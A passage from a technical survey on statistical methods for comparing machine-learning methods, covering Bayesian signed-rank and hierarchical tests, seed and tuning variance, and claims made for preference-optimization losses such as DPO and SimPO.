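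$$\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right)s^2$$

The three probabilities are the areas under this curve to the left of the region, inside it and to the right.

On a data set about annealing steel, AODE led naive Bayes by 1.94 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.58. With $n = 100$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the scale of the posterior is 0.55 points. About 95% of the posterior lies beyond one point in AODE's favor, and nearly all the rest lies inside the region of practical equivalence. The p-value for the same data is 0.0007, but it refers to a gap of any size. The evidence for a gap of more than one point is a good deal weaker.

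With this flat prior, the curve is the same as the one behind the frequentist test. The posterior probability that the apparently worse method is actually better equals half the two-sided p-value. The two analyses therefore use the same arithmetic on a single data set, but differ in the interpretation and the region.

Benavoli and colleagues suggest deciding for an outcome once its probability exceeds 95%. This follows if a wrong decision costs 20 times as much as making none. Applied to all ten pairs of classifiers on the 54 data sets, the rule gives these counts:

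| Frequentist result | Comparisons | Practically different | Practically equivalent | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 199 | 142 | 6 | 51 |
| Not significant | 341 | 0 | 74 | 267 |

The Bayesian test does not confirm about 30% of the significant differences as larger than one point. It does establish equivalence in 80 cases, though 42 of them involve the two nearly identical versions of J48. It leaves 59% of all comparisons undecided, but the three probabilities can still be informative in those cases. On the squash-unstored data set, AODE led naive Bayes by 5.6 points with a p-value of 0.30. The posterior gives a 79% probability that AODE is practically better, 9% that the two are equivalent, and 13% that naive Bayes is practically better. This is weak evidence, but it gives someone who has to choose between them a reason to choose AODE.

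### Many data sets: the Bayesian signed-rank test

To compare two methods over a collection, the Bayesian signed-rank test uses only the average difference on each data set. It treats the collection as a sample from a larger population of data sets whose make-up is unknown. The calculation has four steps:

1. Add an invented data set, the pseudo-observation, on which the difference is zero. This is the prior, and by default it counts for half as much as a real data set.
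2. Draw a random weight for every data set from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive numbers that add up to 1. Each draw describes one possible population, in which data sets like the first make up the first weight's share, and so on.
3. Take every pair of data sets, including each with itself, and average the two differences. Add the product of the two weights to "A better", "equivalent" or "B better", depending on where the average falls.
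4. Repeat this 150,000 times, and report the share of draws in which each outcome had the largest total.

Suppose A leads by 6 points on one data set and by 3 on a second but trails by 3 on a third, and the region is one point. One draw might give these data sets weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, leaving 0.1 for the pseudo-observation. The first two data sets average 4.5, so they add $2 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.24$ to "A better" (doubled because the pair occurs in both orders). The second and third average zero, so they add 0.16 to "equivalent". Over all pairs, the totals are 0.75 for "A better", 0.17 for "equivalent" and 0.08 for "B better", so this draw counts for A.

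The final percentage is the probability that "A better" is the most common outcome in the population, not the share of data sets that favour A. If half of all data sets favoured A, 30% showed no practical difference and 20% favoured B, an analyst who knew these proportions exactly would report 100% for A.

To test how much the invented data set matters, Benavoli and colleagues changed its result from zero to an infinitely large win for one method, and then for the other. With 54 real data sets, most probabilities changed by one or two percentage points and none by more than about four.

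The choice of pseudo-observation matters far more with few data sets. Suppose A beats B by more than two points in each of four settings. The exact two-sided p-value is 0.125, but the Bayesian signed-rank test with its default prior gives A a 99.8% probability of being better. If the pseudo-observation is a huge loss for A instead of a tie, the probability falls to 89%. The test is so confident because each draw only redistributes weight among the observed differences. When all four favour A, only the pseudo-observation can represent a setting where A loses. SimPO's comparison across four settings is such a case.

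### The hierarchical model

The signed-rank test ignores how precisely cross-validation measured the difference on each data set. The hierarchical model of Corani and colleagues uses this information as well, by describing the data at three levels:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{results on data set } i: \quad & x_{i1},\dots,x_{in} \sim \text{Normal}(\delta_i, \sigma_i^2), \text{ with correlation } \rho \\
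\text{true differences:} \quad & \delta_1,\dots,\delta_q \sim \text{Student}(\delta_0, \sigma_0, \nu) \\
\text{population average:} \quad & \delta_0 \sim \text{Uniform}(-1, 1)
\end{aligned}$$

At the lowest level of the model, the cross-validation results on each data set scatter around the true difference $\delta_i$ with standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The true differences scatter around a population average $\delta_0$, where $\sigma_0$ measures how much they vary between data sets and a low $\nu$ allows for a few data sets far from the rest. All of these quantities have priors and are estimated together.

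Because the estimates are joint, each data set influences the others. In a simplified version with the same amount of noise everywhere, the estimate for data set $i$ is

$$\hat{\delta}_i = w\,\bar{x}_i + (1-w)\,\bar{x}, \qquad w = \frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_n^2}$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the average difference observed on that data set, $\bar{x}$ the average over all of them, and $\sigma_n$ the standard error of $\bar{x}_i$. This pull towards the common average is called shrinkage. Say that A leads by 1 point on average, the true leads vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, and one data set shows a lead of 5. If the standard error there is also 1 point, $w$ is 0.5 and the estimate is 3. If the standard error is 3 points, $w$ is 0.1 and the estimate is only 1.4, since most of the lead is probably luck.

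Shrinkage makes the estimates more accurate on average. In one simulation, the plain averages had a typical error of 1.9 points. The hierarchical estimates had an error of 1.3 points with five data sets and 1.1 with fifty, because more data sets give a better estimate of the population. However, shrinkage understates a method's advantage on a data set where it is truly much better.

To predict the result on a new data set, the analyst draws 4,000 combinations of $\delta_0$, $\sigma_0$ and $\nu$ from the posterior. Each combination gives a probability for each of the three outcomes on that data set. For example, a combination that gives 8% for A, 90% for equivalence and 2% for B is counted under equivalence. The reported probabilities are again the shares of combinations in which each outcome was the most likely.

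Corani and colleagues simulated pairs of classifiers that did not differ on average, with 80% of their true differences inside the region of practical equivalence. With 50 data sets, the hierarchical model found the classifiers equivalent about 70% of the time and never found a practical difference. When one classifier was truly better by slightly more than a percentage point, the model detected this less often than the signed-rank test did. When the true difference was above two points, the tests were about equally powerful.

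The prior can matter even with many data sets. Using all 54 data sets, Corani and colleagues replaced their prior for $\nu$ with another from the literature, and the probability that hidden naive Bayes is practically better than J48 rose from 87% to 95%. They kept their own prior because it generally fitted the data better.

A prediction for the next data set, like a p-value over data sets, assumes a representative sample, but these 54 are just the ones on a download page. An earlier Bayesian test by Lacoste and others, from 2012, avoided this assumption by estimating only the probability that A is more accurate on more than half of the data sets at hand. Corani and colleagues consider it a shortcoming that this conclusion does not extend to new data sets, but it may be the only one the data support when the data sets were not sampled from a larger population.

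### Where the verdicts part

The table shows seven of the ten pairs. It leaves out the three that compare the grafted J48 with classifiers other than the plain J48, because the two versions behaved almost identically against those classifiers. Each group of three percentages gives the probabilities that the first classifier is practically better, that the two are equivalent, and that the second is practically better.

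| Pair | Signed-rank p-value | Bayesian signed-rank (%) | Hierarchical (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes – AODE | below 0.001 | 0 / 10 / 90 | 0 / 28 / 72 |
| Naive Bayes – hidden naive Bayes | 0.001 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Naive Bayes – J48 | 0.463 | 23 / 0 / 77 | 20 / 1 / 79 |
| AODE – hidden naive Bayes | 0.654 | 0 / 96 / 4 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| AODE – J48 | 0.077 | 91 / 3 / 6 | 46 / 51 / 3 |
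| Hidden naive Bayes – J48 | 0.067 | 97 / 2 / 2 | 91 / 7 / 2 |
| J48 – grafted J48 | below 0.001 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 0 |

The tests' results differ most for the two versions of J48. Grafting helped on most data sets, so the signed-rank test found a highly significant difference. But the gains were nearly always under a point, and both Bayesian tests gave a practically 100% probability of equivalence. The hierarchical test gave the same result with a region of equivalence half as wide. For AODE and hidden naive Bayes, the Bayesian tests established equivalence, while the p-value of 0.654 supported no conclusion.

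For naive Bayes and AODE the p-value is about one in a million, yet neither Bayesian test reaches 95%, since AODE's lead was small on many data sets. (The tutorial's text puts the hierarchical result at almost 100%, but its table has 72%.)

For hidden naive Bayes against J48, the p-value of 0.067 is not significant, but the Bayesian signed-rank test gives a probability of 97%, which is above the 95% needed for a decision. The Bayesian threshold is less strict, because a 95% probability in one direction corresponds roughly to a two-sided p-value of 0.10. A researcher can therefore turn some results that narrowly miss significance into findings just by switching tests.

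The two Bayesian tests also disagree with each other about AODE and J48. Benavoli and colleagues attribute such disagreements to noise in the cross-validation results, which only the hierarchical model accounts for.

Benavoli and colleagues make no correction for testing ten pairs. They argue that a false alarm requires two methods to be exactly equal, which never happens, and that the region of practical equivalence already makes the tests more cautious. Neither point addresses selection, because a researcher who tries nine methods and reports the best will tend to pick one that was lucky. A hierarchical model of all the methods together would shrink that method's apparent lead, but Benavoli and colleagues left this to future research.

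### From classifiers to language models

Researchers in other fields adopted these methods piecemeal. *Not All Claims are Created Equal* (2019) advised language-processing researchers to state their model and justify their priors when they use Bayesian tests. In *LearnLM* (2024), a Google team compared AI tutors based on expert ratings. Each expert had rated every tutor several times, so the team used hierarchical regressions to avoid counting one person's repeated ratings as independent evidence. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) used a procedure from Benavoli and others to compare, across data sets, two ways of combining human and AI judgements.

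*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, is the most complete framework for language models. It models benchmark scores using nested levels. Each language model has an overall ability, its ability in a domain such as coding varies around that, and its ability on one benchmark varies around its ability in the domain. These abilities are expressed on the log-odds scale, where 50% is zero and 84% is about 1.7, so that predicted scores stay between 0 and 100%.

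One example compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with OpenAI's GPT-4o on two coding and two reasoning benchmarks. Ordinary t-tests and the hierarchical model both favoured GPT-4o on one coding and one reasoning benchmark. Each benchmark had between 257 and 3,498 questions, so the estimates needed little correction from shrinkage.

The choice of average made more difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 47% of coding questions and 84% of reasoning questions correctly. The pooled score was about 78% because there were five times as many reasoning questions. The Bayesian model's overall estimate is midway between the two domain scores. Averaging those scores directly would give a similar estimate without a Bayesian model, although Luettgau and colleagues note that it gives no reliable standard error.

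They recommend the framework particularly for evaluations with fewer than 20 results, where the prior has the most influence. They respond to the charge of subjectivity by arguing that a stated prior is open to criticism, and that a flat prior is often unreasonable too, since people usually know something about how hard a test is. Their own example shows why others should check the prior. Under the prior they chose, domains typically differ from their common average by around 0.1 in log-odds, or 2.5 percentage points near a score of 50%. The actual gap between coding and reasoning was 1.8 in log-odds. The example had thousands of questions, enough to override the prior, but with twenty per domain the prior would have made the two estimated scores nearly equal.

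Luettgau and colleagues also establish equivalence differently from the earlier Bayesian tests. They calculate for each language model an interval that contains its true score with 95% probability. They judge two models different if the intervals don't overlap, and equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. This rule can declare models equivalent merely because there is little data on one of them. Suppose one model gets 5,000 of 10,000 questions right and another gets 5 of 10. The first interval is about 49% to 51% and the second about 23% to 77%, so the rule makes them equivalent, even though the second model could easily be 20 points worse. If the range of differences that count as equivalent were set in advance, the same data would be inconclusive.

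Requiring that two scores' intervals not overlap is too strict a test of whether the scores differ. If two independent scores each have a standard error of one point, their 95% intervals separate only at a gap of 3.9 points, while a direct test of the difference at the 5% level requires a gap of only 2.8. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which proposes Bayesian scoring for models that attempt each problem several times, also uses the overlap rule.

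*Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026) instead calculates the probability that one method's average is better than another's, where a value near 50% means the data are inconclusive. It treats the training sample as random, so its results apply to training methods and not just to the finished models. In this respect it is more relevant than HiBayES to comparing preference losses, because the examples in HiBayES compare finished language models.

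HiBayES shows how to handle repeated attempts at the same task. Luettgau and colleagues ran four language models about ten times on each of 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents. On most tasks a model either succeeded every time or failed every time, so ten attempts at one task gave much less information than one attempt at each of ten tasks. A statistical model that gave each task its own success rate fitted the data better than one that did not.

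Two papers from 2026 extend the nesting. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, by Llewellyn and Gray, groups prompts with similar meanings, because two near-copies of a question provide less evidence than two unrelated ones. *DEPART* separates the variation in multilingual scores into parts due to the model, the benchmark and the language.

Much of the benefit comes from the nested structure and does not require Bayesian statistics. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, used an ordinary random-effects model, with a correction for multiple comparisons, to compare six language models on 1,497 shared questions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) mainly uses frequentist methods, although one of its recommendations for calculating intervals favours a Bayesian method. For the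 US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, compared nested models with simpler averages. The scores were similar, but well-specified nested models estimated the uncertainty more efficiently. Nested models rely on more assumptions, though NIST notes that analysts can check some of these against the data.

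The model in *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) is the easiest to apply to preference losses. It covers nine benchmarks for AI agents and splits a language model's advantage into a part that persists across benchmarks and a part specific to each one. More tasks per benchmark reduce the error due to the choice of tasks, but only more benchmarks average out the benchmark-specific part. If we replace language models with losses and benchmarks with settings, extra prompts can't show whether a loss that won in one setting would win in another. When the relevant comparisons are missing, the model can still produce an estimate, but that estimate reflects the prior.

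## Variation between training runs and the effect of tuning, since 2017

A test across data sets uses one score per method on each data set, so it can't show whether a score came from a lucky training run. Good and bad luck largely cancel over many data sets, but they may not over a few. If two equally good losses get one run each in four settings, one or the other will win all four an eighth of the time. Luck also fails to cancel if one method gets more tries on every data set, for instance because its inventors tune it more than they tune its rivals.

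Researchers had less reason to worry about variation between training runs with the classifiers of the 1990s. Naive Bayes and C4.5 produce the same result whenever they are trained on the same data, so most of the random variation came from the choice of data. Neural networks start from random weights and are trained on examples in random order, so their results can also differ between runs on the same data. Researchers often trained them only once because each run was expensive.

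### Runs that differ only in the seed

Reimers and Gurevych (2017), in *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, studied networks that label the words in a sentence, for example as names of people or places. They retrained two leading name-recognition systems with many random seeds and found differences of about one percentage point, enough to make the same system look either state-of-the-art or mediocre. Significance tests on the test sentences could give a p-value below 0.0001 for the difference between two runs of one system, so researchers who called one run the baseline and the other a new method would have reported a highly significant improvement where there was none.

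Reinforcement learning is even noisier, because the model's own behaviour determines what data it learns from next. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and hyperparameters. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves were clearly apart, with a statistically significant difference (t-test, p = 0.0016). Ten runs can be split this way in 126 ways, so at least one split is likely to look lopsided, and the example doesn't show how often a split would produce such a difference. Still, papers in the field commonly reported five runs or fewer. Henderson and colleagues also found large differences between public implementations of the same algorithm.

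### The precedent of GAN losses

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) pair one network trained to generate images with a second trained to tell those images from real ones. After the first GAN paper in 2014, researchers proposed a series of new losses and usually reported that theirs beat the older ones, much as researchers do with preference losses today.

In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2018) compared seven GAN losses on four image data sets. They gave every loss the same tuning budget, 100 random hyperparameter configurations per data set in the main search, and then retrained the best configuration of each with 50 seeds. Most losses could reach similar scores with enough tuning and restarts, and none consistently beat the "non-saturating" loss from the original 2014 GAN paper.

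The claim that one loss was better in general did not hold up, but the losses did perform differently on different kinds of images. One of them, which added a gradient penalty, did best on photographs of faces and worst on handwritten digits.

### Why more tries give a higher score

Suppose that every training run of a method gives a score with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, following a normal distribution, and that a researcher reports the best of $n$ independent runs. The best score is below a value $x$ only if all $n$ scores are, which has probability $\Phi\big((x-\mu)/\sigma\big)^n$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over this distribution gives

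$$\text{expected best score} = \mu + \sigma e_n, \qquad e_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\, n\, \varphi(z)\, \Phi(z)^{n-1}\, dz$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density.

| Number of tries $n$ | 1 | 3 | 12 | 48 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected lead of the best try over the average, in standard deviations | 0 | 0.85 | 1.63 | 2.23 | 2.51 |

SimPO may have had 48 tries and DPO 12. If so, SimPO's best score would on average be 0.6 standard deviations higher than DPO's even if the two methods were equally good. That is 0.9 points if the standard deviation is 1.5 points.

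The head start recurs in every setting, even though it looks small. If the two methods are equally good, the best of all 60 tries is equally likely to be any one of them, so the method with 48 tries wins 80% of the time. It would win in all four settings 41% of the time. Adding settings makes the problem worse, because the 80% win rate will eventually be statistically significant in a rank test.

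Tuning also finds configurations that really are better. If the configurations' true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and seeds add noise with a standard deviation of 1.5, the observed scores have a standard deviation of 2.5, and the best of 12 is on average 4.1 points above the mean. Noise makes up 36% of the variance, so on average 36% of this lead, or 1.5 points, is luck and disappears when the researcher retrains the chosen configuration with new seeds. This leaves a lead of 2.6 points. The best of 48 leads by 5.6 points on average and retains 3.6 after retraining. The advantage of a wider search therefore remains after retraining, and only equal tuning budgets can remove it. In practice, neighbouring configurations often have similar true scores, so a grid of 48 may be equivalent to fewer than 48 independent tries.

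Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the expected best score for every tuning budget up to the one used. Their method does not assume that scores are normally distributed. If $\hat F(v)$ is the share of observed scores at or below $v$, the probability that the best of $n$ tries is at or below $v$ is $\hat F(v)^n$. With four observed scores of 10, 14, 15 and 21, the expected best score is 15.0 for one try, 17.1 for two and 19.0 for four. The last figure is below 21 because the calculation draws scores with replacement, which makes the estimates somewhat low.

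Their main example compared logistic regression, a simple classifier, with a neural network at rating the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression had the higher expected score when up to about ten configurations of each were tried, and the neural network had the higher score when more were tried, so the better choice depended on how much tuning a user could do.

Searching over random seeds alone has the same effect. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT 2,100 times on four tasks, varying only the initial weights of the added output layer and the order of the data. Both contributed about equally to the variation in scores. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the best run scored about 77%, compared with about 70% in earlier papers for the same model. This seven-point difference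 was as large as the gains reported for some new methods.

### Varying everything together

Repeating a run with new seeds captures only some of the random variation in a comparison. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured each source of variation by training 200 times while holding the other sources fixed. They used five tasks: two language tasks with BERT, two image tasks, and predicting which protein fragments bind to certain immune molecules.

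The choice of training and test data caused the most variation. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance as the data, and about as much as the order of the examples. Twenty independent hyperparameter searches of 200 trials each, run on the same data, ended with scores that varied about as much as those from different initial weights.

Ideally, every run would have new data, new seeds and its own hyperparameter search. Bouthillier and colleagues put the time for 100 such runs at 1,070 hours, compared with 21 hours for searching once and reusing the result. But runs that share a search are correlated, because a poor configuration affects them all. Adding more runs therefore can't remove all of the variance, as with Nadeau and Bengio's overlapping data splits.

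When only the initial weights varied, even 100 runs gave no more information than about two ideal runs. When everything except the hyperparameter search varied, 100 runs gave as much information as between 2 and 100 ideal runs, depending on the task. Both approaches took the same amount of computing, so researchers have little reason to vary only the initial weights.

To decide between two methods, Bouthillier and colleagues recommend this procedure:

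1. Train both methods $k$ times. Use new data splits and seeds each time, but give both methods the same ones within each pair of runs.
2. Count the share of pairs in which A scores higher. This estimates the probability of outperforming, $P(A>B)$.
3. Draw $k$ pairs at random with replacement, recalculate the share, and repeat many times. The middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval.
4. Call A better if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75.

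Pairing cancels luck that affects both methods. If the scores within pairs have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of their difference. The value of 0.75 is a convention that separated noise from typical published improvements on the five tasks. If runs are independent and their scores are normally distributed with equal spread, it corresponds to a gap of about 0.95 standard deviations between the two methods' averages.

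The fourth step is more lenient than it looks. If A wins 20 of 29 pairs, its estimated probability of winning is 0.69, with an interval from about 0.52 to 0.86. The rule counts this as a meaningful improvement, although the data show only that the probability could be above 0.75. A researcher who wants evidence that it is above 0.75 would need the lower end of the interval to exceed that value.

Bouthillier and colleagues tested the procedure in simulations based on the measured variances:

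| Rule for calling A better | False alarms | Missed improvements |
|---|---|---|
| One run each, with a lead of about 2 standard deviations | about 10% | about 75% |
| Average of 50 runs, with the same lead | under 5% | about 90% |
| Probability of outperforming, 50 runs | about 5% | about 30% |

The average published improvement on these tasks was a lead of two standard deviations. The first rule is stricter than the common practice of putting the higher score in bold, which has a false-alarm rate of 50% when two methods are equally good. The second rule misses so many real improvements because it requires the same large lead no matter how precisely 50 runs have measured the difference between the methods.

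By a standard formula, the procedure needs 29 runs per method for a 95% chance of detecting a difference when the true probability that a run of A beats a run of B is 0.75, and more than 700 when it is 0.55. However, the formula is for a test that compares every run of A with every run of B. Counting wins only within pairs is less powerful. With 29 pairs, A needs at least 20 wins, which happens 83% of the time when the true probability is 0.75.

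### A few runs in each of several settings

Few researchers have the resources for 29 runs, but many have three to five in each of several settings. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) developed methods for this case. They trained several game-playing algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games and showed that conclusions from a few runs often differed from those of a fuller analysis.

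Their summary score, the interquartile mean, pools the runs from all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With three seeds in each of four settings, it averages the middle six of the 12 scores. A single extreme score can't dominate this average as it can an ordinary mean. The median is robust too, but it uses less of the data, so nearly half the scores could be zero without changing it.

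An analyst can estimate uncertainty with a stratified bootstrap, which means drawing three runs with replacement from the three in each setting, recalculating the interquartile mean, and repeating this thousands of times. The range spanned by the middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. Resampling within each setting keeps the mix of settings fixed, and pooling results across settings makes the interval usable even when no single setting has enough runs for its own.

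Agarwal and colleagues also calculate a probability of improvement. In each setting, they compare every run of A with every run of B, counting a tie as half a win, and then average over settings. If A scores 21, 23 and 24 and B scores 20, 22 and 22, A wins seven of the nine comparisons, or 78%. Like Bouthillier's measure, this probability does not depend on the size of the lead, so a method that always wins by 0.1 points gets 100%.

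The interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest, needs some care when used to compare preference losses. Scores differ far more between settings than between losses. With three runs in each of four settings, the lowest quarter could easily be all three runs from the hardest setting, and the highest quarter all three from the easiest. The interquartile mean would then ignore half the settings. Subtracting the average DPO score in each setting first would largely avoid this.

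The bootstrap also understates the uncertainty when there are few runs. For a simple average over settings with three runs each, its standard error is about 18% too small. With one run per setting, every draw returns the same run, so the interval has zero width and the bootstrap can't estimate the variation between runs.

### Seeds in language-model post-training

Measurements from 2026 differ widely on how much the seed matters in the later training of language models. The most alarming comes from Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, who used supervised fine-tuning to make models reason in Greek. When accuracy didn't improve, they spent several weeks building five more sets of training data before they trained one configuration of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model three times, changing only the seed.

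Three training runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on 1,000 questions, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The range of 7.7 points exceeded every effect of data or recipe the researchers had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions. They describe training variance as roughly twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points from the choice of questions, but don't show the calculation. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, the equivalent margin for variation between seeds is ±8.6 points, about two and a half times as large.

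Three runs are too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely, and its 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7 points. The low score also partly reflects formatting, since 41% of answers in that run lacked the requested final line, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. Other outcomes varied little. All three models reasoned in Greek, at a median length of 132 to 152 words. Seed variance therefore depends on what a researcher measures as well as on the training. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that, at a standard deviation of 4.4 points, a 90% chance of detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would need about 11 seeds per recipe, and that an effect of 3.2 points would need about 40.

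In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained language models by reinforcement learning with rewards assigned by coin flip, to find out what a model can gain without learning which answers are correct. In one experiment, they replaced the text of mathematics questions with random tokens and compared keeping the instruction to solve a mathematics problem with removing it. Each condition had 32 seeds and started from an accuracy of 20.5%.

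With the instruction, the best run reached 68.5%, but runs lost 3 points on average. A paper that reported only the best seed would have shown a gain of 48 points. Mao and colleagues plot the best runs prominently, but they also show the individual runs and note that a maximum depends on the number of seeds.

The researchers chose their statistical comparisons after seeing the results, so they applied Holm's correction to all 290 exploratory tests together. Scores changed by an average of 12.6 points in either direction with the instruction and 1.1 without it, a difference that remained significant after correction (p ≈ 0.0000001). But gains of more than ten points occurred in 4 of 32 runs with the instruction and none without it, which was not significant even before correction (p = 0.125). The data therefore show that the instruction makes training more volatile, but not that it makes large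 improvements more common.

Large differences can also fail the test when there are few seeds. When two checkpoints of one model were trained with rewards for correct answers, the later checkpoint ended 26 points higher on average and scored higher with all four seeds. But four pairs can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.125, the same limit as for four data sets.

Some of the distributions were far from normal. In one condition with eight seeds, four runs rose from 13.5% to between 59% and 77.5%, while the other four showed no comparable rise. The average gain was 26.8 points, compared with 8.9 in an earlier experiment with five other seeds and different test questions. An average over a few seeds depends mostly on how many runs happen to succeed.

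The most direct evidence on preference optimization comes from *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026). They trained models on survey answers typical of US Democrats and Republicans, mixed in 11 proportions, and measured how often the models sided with each party. All models began with supervised fine-tuning. Some then had DPO, and others had group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each prompt and rewards each relative to the group's average. The table gives the typical standard deviation across three seeds, in percentage points of agreement with one party.

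| Starting model | Fine-tuning only | Followed by DPO | Followed by GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.2 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.3 | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.3 | 1.2 | 6.4 |

DPO varied least on all three models. GRPO varied much more on two of them, perhaps because it trains on answers that the model samples during training, while DPO's pairs are fixed. Each figure combines 11 proportions, so it is less noisy than a standard deviation from three runs alone. But models trained with the same seed shared a starting point, so the 11 results are not independent.

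If such a difference in noise holds for benchmark scores, it would bias comparisons that report each method's best run. With standard deviations of 6.4 and 2.3 points, the best of 12 tries is 10.4 points above average for the noisier method and 3.7 for the steadier one. Retraining the chosen configuration with new seeds removes this bias, but equal tuning budgets don't.

Results sometimes vary less between seeds. Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, trained a four-billion-parameter model to imitate its own majority answers to mathematics problems. Three runs scored 76.4%, 75.7% and 75.8% on 83 problems, a standard deviation of less than half a point. On a harder set of 30 problems, the standard deviation was 1.7 points. The stability may be partly because training lasted only about a dozen steps and each score averaged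 32 answers per problem.

Sampling new answers from the same trained model changed the scores by a similar amount, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.8 points on the 83 problems and 0.7 to 1.2 points on the 30 problems. Much of the apparent difference between training runs could therefore be noise from decoding. None of these four studies measured how much a judge's win rate varies between seeds, so researchers who compare preference losses by win rate can't safely use a standard deviation from any of them.

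## The claims made for new preference losses since 2023

The claims for the best-known preference losses rest mainly on win rates, and how much those vary across random seeds is largely unknown. Meng and colleagues made the broadest of the original comparisons, for SimPO. They compared nine losses in four settings but do not describe repeating any training runs.

### DPO and its first rivals

Rafailov and colleagues claimed that DPO controls the sentiment of generated text better than PPO, matches or beats it at summarization and single-turn dialogue, and needs little tuning. They tested these three tasks on models of up to 6 billion parameters. For sentiment, where a classifier supplied the true reward, they tried four strengths of the penalty with each algorithm. For summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to a human-written summary about 61% of the time, compared with 57%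 for PPO. The dialogue comparison with PPO was indirect. The public PPO model they tried did no better than its untuned base model, so they used the best of 128 sampled answers as a rough stand-in.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues made a mainly theoretical case for IPO. If one answer in a pair always wins in the data, DPO can keep widening the gap between the two answers until the KL penalty has almost no effect. IPO prevents this by setting a fixed target for the gap. They illustrated this on toy problems with three possible answers and no language model. Ethayarajh and colleagues claimed that KTO matches or exceeds losses that need pairs, on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, with GPT-4 as the judge.

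In the best-known result for ORPO, models of 2.7 to 7 billion parameters trained with it on one public data set beat some larger chat models. The larger models also differed in their starting models and data, so the result compares finished models and gives little evidence about the loss.

### How SimPO scores an answer

Meng and colleagues designed SimPO to remove a mismatch in DPO. DPO's reward compares an answer's probability with its probability under the reference model, but a model generating text uses only its own probabilities. Among the training pairs that a DPO-trained model ranked correctly by DPO's reward, almost half had a rejected answer with the higher average log-probability per token. SimPO trains on that average directly:

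$$\text{SimPO loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log m(y_w) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log m(y_l) - \gamma\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer and $\gamma$ is the target margin. Dividing by $|y|$, called length normalization, matters because every extra token lowers an answer's total log-probability. Suppose the preferred answer has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.8, and the rejected one has 100 tokens with an average of −1.0. The totals are −160 and −100, so the rejected answer scores higher by 60, even though the preferred answer's average is higher by 0.2. A loss based on totals would have to make the long answer far more probable to close that gap, and Meng and colleagues found that such training led to long, repetitive text.

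With a margin, the preferred answer needs a larger lead to reach the same loss. With $\beta = 2$, the lead of 0.2 becomes a scaled gap of 0.4. Without a margin, the predicted probability that the preferred answer wins is 60% and the loss is 0.51. A margin of 1 lowers the probability to 35% and raises the loss to 1.04, so the pair has a stronger influence on training. Throughout the range tested, increasing the margin improved the ranking of held-out pairs, but the win rate rose and then fell.

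In one setting, dropping the reference model cut training time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10% compared with a standard implementation of DPO. These savings hardly depend on the choice of seed or judge, but Meng and colleagues note that a more careful implementation of DPO could save the same memory.

### Nine losses in four settings

The four settings combine two model families, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, with two ways of preparing the model and the data. In the Base settings, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned the raw model on public conversations and then trained it on UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs. In the Instruct settings, they started with the developers' instruction-tuned model, sampled five answers from it for each UltraFeedback prompt, and used a separate scoring model to pick the best and worst as a new pair.

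The comparison also included RRHF and SLiC-HF, two ranking losses with a supervised fine-tuning term; CPO, which resembles SimPO without length normalization but adds a supervised fine-tuning term; and R-DPO, which adds a length penalty to DPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and the number of hyperparameter combinations tried for each loss. The third column is based on the assumption that the researchers tried every combination at all four learning rates.

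| Loss | Loss-specific combinations | With four learning rates | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct | Llama 3 Base | Llama 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | 4 | 16 | 11.6 | 25.3 | 12.1 | 31.3 |
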